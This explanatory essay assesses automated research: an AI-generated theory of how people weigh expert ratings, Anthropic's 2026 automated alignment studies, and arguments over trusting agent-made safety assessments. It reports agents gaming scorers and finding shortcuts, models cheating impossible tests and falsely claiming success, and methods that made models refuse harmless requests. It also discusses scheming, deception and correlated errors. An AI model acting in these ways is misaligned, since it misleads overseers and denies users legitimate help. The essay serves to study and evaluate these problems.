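where ε is the share of answers that are guesses and β measures how consistently the person follows the scores.

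In this example with invented numbers, four experts with validities of 80%, 80%, 70% and 60% give product A the ratings 1, 4, 2 and 2, and product B the ratings 0, 5, 2 and 2. The last two experts rate the products equally. Under weighted adding, the first two cancel out because each prefers a different product by one point, so the predicted choice is an even split.

Now let α = 0.5 and *s* = 1, so that *u*(*x*) = √(*x* + 1) − 1. Going from 0 to 1 raises *u* by 0.414, but going from 4 to 5 raises it by only 0.213. Each of these experts has a weight of 0.8/2.9 = 0.276, so A's value is higher by 0.276 × (0.414 − 0.213) = 0.055. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 62% of people should choose A.

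### The preregistered study

Before collecting data, the developers registered three hypotheses, the pairs of products, the definitions of the theories, the exclusion rules and the analysis code. They used simulations to set the sample sizes and recruited 50 new participants for one online experiment and 100 for another. The first hypothesis was that people would choose as the new theory predicted on pairs where an older theory predicted a different choice. The second was that an advantage at the low end of the scale would outweigh an equal advantage at the high end, as in the example. The third was that the same differences would matter less when all the ratings involved went up by the same amount.

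| Hypothesis | Result | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, against weighted adding | 63.2% of choices followed the new theory | 0.49 |
| 1, against tallying | 67.8% | 0.80 |
| 1, against take-the-best | 63.4% | 0.56 |
| 2, low-end advantage | 58.2% chose it | 0.42 |
| 3, raised ratings | Choices of the target product fell from 77.4% to 74.5% | 0.18 |

Here *d* is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across participants, and researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. Guessing would give 50% for the first two hypotheses and no change for the third.

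The first two results are solid. The 95% confidence interval for the second, for instance, runs from 54.3% to 62.1%. The third result is weak because, although its one-sided *p*-value is 0.036, the two-sided interval runs from −0.3 to 6.1 percentage points and includes zero. The developers acknowledge this in the supplement and note that they had preregistered a one-sided test. That is a fair defense because the theory predicts a direction, but the result adds little to the other two.

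The third effect, a drop from 77.4% to 74.5%, lowers the log-odds by about 13%. In the study's example, a two-point difference in ratings moves from the low end (2 against 0) to the high end (5 against 3). Under the square-root curve above, the difference should then count for 39% less. People's real curve may be much closer to a straight line, which the theory allows because α can go up to 1, where the curve is straight. But the developers registered no minimum effect size, so almost any reliably positive effect would have counted as a success.

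### The rival that the follow-up left out

In the other final theory from the second run, people treat a rating as satisfactory if it is at or above a threshold, and add up the validities of the experts whose ratings are satisfactory. Its error in the ten experiments matched that of the diminishing-returns theory, and its correlation with people's choices was slightly but not significantly higher (0.80 against 0.77).

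The developers chose between the two theories after looking at scatter plots. The threshold theory predicted a nearly even split, between 45% and 55%, for 72 of the 134 pairs, compared with 27 for diminishing returns. They argue that these near-even predictions inflated the threshold theory's correlation. A theory that makes fewer such predictions is easier to test, so choosing diminishing returns is defensible. But the developers had not set this criterion beforehand, and the two theories' predictions were equally accurate on average.

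The threshold program's predictions may have been so cautious because of how it sets thresholds. The code, which the supplement prints in full, draws each simulated person's threshold from between 0 and 10, whatever the rating scale. If ratings stop at 5, half of the simulated people have a threshold that no rating can reach, so they find every product equally unsatisfactory and guess. Nothing in the verbal theory implies this, so the developers may have rejected a sound idea because its program was poorly calibrated.

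AutoCog does not check for this kind of mismatch. It tests whether a program runs and predicts the data, but not whether the program expresses the theory stated in words. The developers acknowledge this and describe translating words into code as an unsolved problem in their field. These programs are short enough that a person can compare one with its stated theory in a few minutes.

*Seeing Stars* (2018) provides independent reason to take thresholds seriously. It reports that people reading customer reviews tend to sort ratings into positive (4s and 5s) and negative (1s and 2s), and pay too little attention to differences within each group.

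The preregistered study compared diminishing returns only with the three older theories, and the supplement's table of results adds no test against the threshold theory. Whether the study can distinguish diminishing returns from the threshold theory depends on the pairs of products. Suppose that three experts with validities of 82%, 80% and 78% rate one product 5, 5 and 0 and another 3, 3 and 3. All three older theories favour the first product, but diminishing returns, with the constants used above, narrowly favours the second. A person with a threshold of 1, 2 or 3 would also choose the second, because all three experts' ratings of it meet the threshold and only two of their ratings of the first do. That person's choice would then count as evidence for diminishing returns.

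Hilbig and Moshagen had warned about this problem. They simulated 1,000 people who followed a strategy missing from the list of candidates, and their method classified 93% of them as tallying and the rest as guessing. When they added a fully flexible baseline model to the list, the method correctly left 99.9% unclassified. A similar baseline would have strengthened the first hypothesis test.

The test of the second hypothesis gives stronger evidence against the threshold theory. When one product is rated 1 and 4 and the other 0 and 5, the theory predicts a preference only among people with a threshold of 1, who choose the first product, and people with a threshold of 5, who choose the second. AutoCog's program treats these two groups as equally common, so it predicts an even split, provided the design balances the experts' validities. A version with a threshold in the middle of the scale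 also predicts an even split. The observed 58.2% counts against both versions.

It does not rule out thresholds altogether. If thresholds of 1 were more common than thresholds of 5 by about 16 percentage points, and people followed the rule without error, the theory would also predict 58%. The same imbalance would produce a positive result for the third hypothesis.

Individual participants' choices could distinguish the theories. If a person uses one threshold, only one step on the scale matters to them. Under diminishing returns, every step matters to each person, but each matters a little less than the one below. The developers recorded each participant's choices and registered the pairs and the theories' definitions, so a critic could make a first comparison without recruiting anybody.

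### How far the evidence reaches

The theory of diminishing returns fits the data it came from, which is the first of the four claims that trust may concern. The fit isn't perfect, though. With 25 people per experiment, chance alone would give a perfect theory an average error of at most 0.01, and this theory's average error is 0.018.

The preregistered study also supports the second claim, that the theory predicts new data of the same kind, for the direction of people's preferences but not their exact strength. The team that built AutoCog ran the study and chose the rivals and the pairs.

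There is no evidence for the third claim, that the theory predicts data gathered differently. It was the other theory that transferred to the 2014 study, and yes-or-no ratings cannot reveal a curve anyway. The curve could come partly from how the ratings were displayed. AutoCog's experiments showed each numerical rating as a filled bar with the number beside it, and people notice a given difference less easily between long bars than between short ones. Another team could test this by showing numerals alone, or describing the experts' opinions in words, and checking whether the curve remains.

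The fourth claim is that people actually compress each rating before weighing it. The evidence does not establish this, because a threshold theory can still explain the same choices. The developers call the regularity a new and confirmed fact about how people decide, and note that it resembles the diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory. That resemblance makes the theory more plausible than an arbitrary formula with the same score, and also makes it less surprising that a language model proposed it.

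The paper reports only one run with human participants for each kind of rating, so nobody knows whether AutoCog would reach the same theory again. When Prystawski and colleagues repeated their loop, the runs produced different accounts of the mechanism. Paying 250 new participants to repeat AutoCog's second run would cost about $200.

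## Automated alignment research: which findings held on new tasks and models

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. In April and August 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported two studies in which AI agents did some of this research. The agents produced training methods rather than theories, but each method comes with the claim that training a model this way will make it behave better. Like a theory, that claim can hold on the data used to develop it and fail elsewhere.

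The main reason to automate this work is a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the April study, that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Time spent on well-specified problems also leaves researchers less time for vaguer ones that need human judgement. Alignment research done at human speed could also fall behind, because AI models already help to develop their successors, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out.

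Agents do best when they have a score to improve, and both Anthropic studies used problems that had one. The essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. However, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent's errors can go unnoticed on tasks that people are bad at judging.

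### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will then be wrong. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model takes the place of people and labels the examples that a stronger model learns from. In the main task, the weak model compared two replies to a chat message and labeled one as better.

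The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 65% then has a PGR of 0.25, and one that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

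The agents worked about 800 hours in total over five days, equal to ten weeks of full-time work for two people. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that humans could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be right, but nobody has tried it, and doing that much work in five days is useful either way.

The 0.97 also partly reflects repeated attempts on the test set. The agents could submit predictions for it as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned it into a validation set. Half of the design was meant to be an out-of-distribution test, with chat examples from two other collections, but the agents' scores covered those examples too.

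### From chat to mathematics, code and a production model

A transfer test gives better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to two new tasks, judging the correctness of math solutions and of code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but could not add or remove parts of a method. The test therefore shows whether the same parts work on new tasks when the settings can be adjusted, not whether each method works unchanged.

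The top-scoring method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues say this is because it relies heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, which are much poorer for code. If they are right, the method does work, but only on tasks where those guesses are good enough, and someone could check them in advance.

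The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between helpful replies. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's news page describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the search. The trial did not include the method that scored 0.97, so The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* goes too far in reporting that the results had vanished in production.

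The method's design suggests why it gained so little. It corrects the teacher's labels before the student is trained on them. To do this, it prompts the untrained strong model to judge which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's judgments with the teacher's labels.

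To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the teacher labels reply A as better, and its labels are right 70% of the time on examples like this one. If the strong model gives reply B an 80% chance of being better, the odds that A is better are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58, or a probability of 37%, so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the odds are (0.7/0.3) × (0.48/0.52) = 2.15, or a probability of 68%, so the method keeps the teacher's label.

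On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to be useful for correcting the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, because they had the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first. So we can't tell from this trial whether the method fails on large models or would have worked with better questions.

### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution test

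Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat data because the agents had found ways to solve the other two tasks without learning anything about supervision. Methods based on these shortcuts passed the out-of-distribution tests for both tasks.

| Task | Shortcut | What the test changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The most common answer to a problem is usually correct | Problems from a different source, a mathematics competition |
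| Code | Some language models write correct code more often than others, and one can tell which solutions come from the same model | Harder problems |

Neither change removes the regularity the shortcut relies on. If only four of ten solutions to a hard competition problem have the right answer, and the six wrong solutions give five different answers, the right answer is still the most common. Similarly, a language model that writes better code than the others on easy problems will probably do so on hard ones too.

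The watering theory would also pass a test on trays grown in winter in the same greenhouse. An out-of-distribution test catches a shortcut only if it changes whatever produces the shortcut, and the tester has to guess what that is. Wen and colleagues guessed some possibilities. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone could not predict the label. But they did not foresee the shortcuts the agents found.

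Counting answers predicts which solutions are correct, so it might be good enough for someone who only wants a list of correct solutions. It is useless for the study's purpose because the strong model learns nothing from its teacher. It also requires several solutions to the same problem, each with a final answer to count, so it can't be used to choose between two chat replies. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several datasets at once, then testing the methods they find on new datasets.

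### Ten failures, with separate benchmarks for search and test

The August study followed much of this advice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. (The paper first appeared under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

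Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. The agents could not train the model to imitate a stronger one, so most methods trained it partly on its own answers, filtered or relabelled by fixed rules.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

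(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, served as a test.

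| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed in the search | What the unseen benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% | New dataset, with repeated pushback |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | Science questions |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | New dataset, on checking summaries |
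| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | New games from one of the search benchmarks |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | A different privacy law, from one of the search benchmarks |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | New kind of disguise and a different grader |
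| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | A model that uses tools |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | Choices in text adventures |

For all ten failures, the method that scored highest in the search also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. This is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the search benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for power seeking and privacy, because their tests came from benchmarks that the agents had already optimised for and may share artifacts with those benchmarks. Beating an untrained model also doesn't show that the agents found anything better than what researchers already use. Testing that would require a comparison with an established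 training method on the unseen benchmarks.

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system then froze the paper so the agent could not change its explanation to suit the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the paper. This is close to preregistration, and it leaves a description of every attempt, including the failures. But in the example that Chen and colleagues print, the agent wrote only that the method should transfer to new questions, without giving a result that would count against it. Freezing the papers also doesn't reduce the chance that the best of the 150 scores was lucky.

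The agents' methods also seem to have made models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, they could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that the methods preserved general capability, and changed this to "largely preserving" in the later one.

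### Larger models and open-ended audits

Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. For each failure, they used whichever of the leading methods had done best on the unseen benchmark. The gains held for all ten failures. In four cases the larger model also came from a different family, such as Microsoft's Phi instead of Meta's Llama, which makes the test harder. But the largest model had only about 14 billion parameters.

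The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents a situation meant to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The agents had not optimised for these ratings, and nobody had used them to choose a method. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

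These audits are the best test in the study because they share no format or scenarios with the benchmarks. But they are not fully independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the agents ran on another Claude model, so they may all miss the same kinds of bad behaviour.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the ranking. The table gives the average ratings after three turns.

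| Method's place in the search ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winner closed 79% of the gap on the search benchmarks and 86% of the distance to a perfect rating of 1 in the audit. On deception, it closed 82% on the benchmarks but only 28% in the audit. The two scales measure different things, so the figures need not match, but someone who had read only the deception benchmark score would expect a much more honest model than the audit found.

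The winner also did little or no better in the audits than a method from the middle of the ranking. The last part of the search may have mostly fitted peculiarities of the benchmarks, or the audits may have been too imprecise to show a small improvement. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. A developer might still prefer a simple mid-ranked method to a complicated winner.

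### Searching on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks had mattered by running some searches with only one. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents had optimised for. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated the test at a larger scale on jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then scored each team's winning method on three measures the team had not optimised. On average, these scores hardly differed from those of the untrained model.

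A plausible explanation is that benchmarks built by different people have different artifacts. A method that exploits the wording of one benchmark will leave scores on the others unchanged, so its geometric mean score is zero. The failed predictions for schizophrenia patients showed that more varied data do not always help, so a direct comparison is useful here, even if it covers only two of the ten failures.

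The same shortcut can still work on several benchmarks. The easiest way to score well on most tests of harmful behaviour is to refuse everything. When the jailbreak teams optimised a single benchmark, some of their methods closed over 80% of the gap by making the model refuse harmless requests too, and in the worst case it answered only 6% of them. The researchers used a set of harmless requests to identify and reject such methods. A fourth benchmark of harmful requests would not have exposed the shortcut.

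### Fixing ten failures at once

The main searches dealt with one failure at a time, so a method could have fixed one and worsened another without anybody noticing. The agents' best method against deception was a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when somebody rephrases a question or adds pressure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy in models they had deliberately given bad habits.

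Chen and colleagues ran two longer searches, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. All ten improved in both models. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger. This is evidence that, at least among these ten, fixing one failure need not worsen another.

But these searches used Petri to score every attempt, so the final ratings come from the search itself, and no separate test remained to check them. The winning version of the larger model also met the limit on refusing harmless requests by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale. With hundreds of submissions and a noisy check, it may well have passed by luck. Testing it on a new set of harmless requests would show whether it had.

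The same problem affects the trial closest to real use. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model.

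The result is striking for so little data. But the comparison probably favours the agent, because the agent had optimised for the audit used to score it, while Anthropic's full training presumably had broader aims. The comparison also doesn't cover failures outside the ten.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research to propose training methods. Participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it on the search benchmarks. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

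The humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could learn from each score and try again. This matters a great deal under a geometric mean, because failing just one benchmark can sharply lower an idea's overall score, and the humans had no chance to fix such a failure. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

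The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it. Selection alone probably cannot explain the difference on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. It could explain more of the difference on sycophancy, where the figures were 26% and 12%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

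Anthropic's summary makes the difference between agents and human researchers look larger than it was. It says that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best methods from several searches, while the second averages all six human ideas, including the bad ones. The summary also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same basic mechanism.

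Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 searches, and the agents reached about the same scores as in 30 searches without one. Even when five agents started from five different human ideas, they were soon trying similar methods. In the April study, by contrast, giving each agent a different starting direction helped considerably.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that humans still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. This fits with the August result if human judgement matters most before there is a score to improve. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

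### What changed between April and August

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the search | One chat task | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| What agents submitted for scoring | Predictions for the test examples | A trained model, without seeing the test examples |
| Record of each attempt | Shared findings and code | A paper frozen before training, checked against the code |
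| Tests outside the search | Two methods on mathematics and code | Unseen benchmarks, larger models and audits |
| Trial on a Claude model | Gain within the noise | 65% of the gap closed, on the audit used in the search |

The methods from August transferred more consistently, but the better design may not be the only reason. The agents also ran on a newer model and worked on a different problem. Methods for training a model to stop caving in to users may transfer more easily than methods for training it under a weak teacher. Only the searches with a single benchmark isolate one feature of the design, and they suggest that using several benchmarks improved transfer. In both studies, some agents gamed the scorer, and the researchers excluded the attempts they detected.

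Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a reward. Developers often train models further in this way. The methods may also have damaged abilities that the researchers did not measure, such as writing code. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and testing a fix for those would take far longer than half an hour of training and a set of short questions.

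Anthropic's researchers also chose the benchmarks and ran all of these tests. They have published the code for both studies, so an outside team could retrain the same models with the winning methods and score them on its own benchmarks. The most useful experiment missing from the April study is a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

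## Safety conclusions that cannot be tested directly

A developer can test a training method in a production trial. Before releasing a model more capable than any so far, the developer also has to judge whether the model would do serious harm if it had the chance. Nobody can safely give it that chance, so the judgement has to rest on other evidence.

Developers already publish safety assessments, which are overall judgements, drawn from many studies, of how likely an AI system is to be dangerous. One example is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview. It concludes that the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. As AI agents do more of the research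 behind such assessments, people need to know how far to rely on the conclusions.

### Why errors might go unnoticed

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan for handing alignment research over to agents. People first check that the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then work on aligning the next, more capable model and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, that model joins the work and helps assess its own successor.

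Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could lead developers to trust a dangerous model even if no agent sabotages the research. Sabotage would make matters worse, but their argument and the one below both exclude it.

Their first premise, which is hard to dispute, is that researchers have to measure alignment by proxies. Researchers most want to know how a model behaves when it could cause serious harm, but they can't observe this. Instead they use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity.

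The second premise is that people are bad at judging what the proxies show. Experts disagree about how much an honesty test reveals about a far more capable model, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. Combining many studies into one probability is hard for the same reason. Some tasks without explicit criteria are easy to check, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but these are not. If developers train agents on people's ratings of such work, the agents will learn people's mistakes too.

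Science usually recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, but abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of special relativity. The third premise is that alignment research can't count on this kind of correction, because a developer who trusts an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. However, Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, and developers can learn from it. The premise applies best to a model that behaves well until it is able to do serious harm.

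So far, the argument applies equally to research by people. Its last step is that errors will be harder to find when agents do the research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons of varying strength.

Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will be those that people tend to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a body of research contains 100 errors and reviewers can see 80 of them. Training then removes 70 of the visible errors, which leaves 30, of which reviewers can see only ten. If they find those ten and still assume that they catch 80% of errors, they will conclude that two or three remain, when 20 do. Training can therefore make reviewers overconfident even if it adds no errors.

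Training may also add errors if it rewards agents for results that only look right. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Testers caught this behaviour because they knew the tasks had no honest solution, but reviewers of new research usually don't know whether one exists.

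Agents may also make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes a real case in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked a model for a dataset of questions that each required combining several sources, and the model wrote questions that contained their own answers. Reviewers may not think to look for such mistakes. But a reviewer is less likely to share a blind spot with an agent than with a colleague from the same field, so it isn't clear that unfamiliar mistakes are harder to find overall.

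Another reason is volume, since more papers contain more errors and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them. An assessor can ignore most of the papers, but then has to trust whoever picks the important ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could read closely. The new studies would be scored on how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. This would make the research easier to review, but studies that reproduced the original errors would also score well.

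A safety solution for a system much more intelligent than people might depend on arguments that nobody can follow. This problem matters more for later stages of automation than for the present. A developer could refuse to rely on such arguments, but would then have to give up any solution that needs them. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof that no human has understood, but nobody knows how to state "this model is safe" as a theorem.

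The remaining reason is that agents' errors may be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. This reason has the best evidence, and it matters most when someone combines many studies.

### How much a hundred related studies are worth

Suppose that *n* studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

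σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

For *m* independent studies it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be just as informative:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Number of studies | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

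As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.2 no number of studies is worth more than five independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar bounds for sources of information in general.

Correlated errors can have a large effect on a safety assessment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor starts with a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and that each favourable study would halve the odds on its own. Ten independent studies would lower the chance to about 0.1%. If the studies' errors are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ = 0.2, ten studies lower it only to about 8%. A hundred lower it to about 3%, and further studies barely reduce it.

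The relevant correlation is between the studies' errors, not their results, since ten studies may agree simply because they are all correct. Errors become correlated when the agents share training, human reviewers share biases, or the studies share methods and assumptions.

Estimating ρ requires cases with known answers. Researchers have estimated it for panels of AI judges, where they can mark each judgement as right or wrong and see how often two judges err on the same question. Examples include *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026).

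| Panel | Task | Average ρ | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | Pick the better of two replies | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | Pick the better of two replies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
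| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | Check product data for online shops | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Kohli also estimated that ten human judges on the same kind of task are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This supports the claim that AI errors are more correlated than human ones, but the comparison favours the humans because the correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. The AI result doesn't depend on this scoring method, because the nine models' errors were just as correlated on a task with fixed answers.

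Evidence from the panels is mixed on whether it helps to use models from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, ρ was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but Kohli found a much smaller difference (0.44 against 0.39). Hossain and colleagues preregistered the prediction that models from the same family would share more errors, which held on one dataset but failed on another. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models in the table (91.5% against 93.3%).

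These judges answered short questions, and ρ may differ for whole research projects. An assessor could estimate ρ for alignment research by having agents run many studies on models with planted flaws and counting how often two studies are wrong about the same model.

Even a good estimate of the average can miss a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why language models behave as they do. Suppose the papers would show whether a model is scheming if the theory is right, but would come out favourable for any model if it is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, ten favourable papers lower the chance of scheming only from 50% to 9%, and ten thousand would lower it no further. The correlation between the studies' errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had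 assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

### The case for optimism

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they can check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can run experiments and test predictions, or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record of evaluating such work is much weaker.

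On this view, much alignment research is ordinary science. For example, researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, vary it and test rival explanations. They also have advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore expects people to be able to evaluate this work about as well as they evaluate biology or physics, if the agents aren't scheming.

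Agents that did this work well could then help automate conceptual research by testing ways to check it. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also study how models trained on easy problems handle harder ones that people can still check, before anyone trusts the models on problems people can't check.

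Carlsmith adds that companies have a strong commercial reason to solve these problems, because they need to evaluate AI work in many fields. But he points out that although a company can try again after a failed training run, it may not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith wants agents as good as the best human researchers, while some of the reasons that Bowkis and colleagues give apply mainly to systems far beyond human ability. He also grants that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think this step is likely to go wrong. The two sides mainly disagree about whether methods that work on questions with known answers will also work for combining the evidence.

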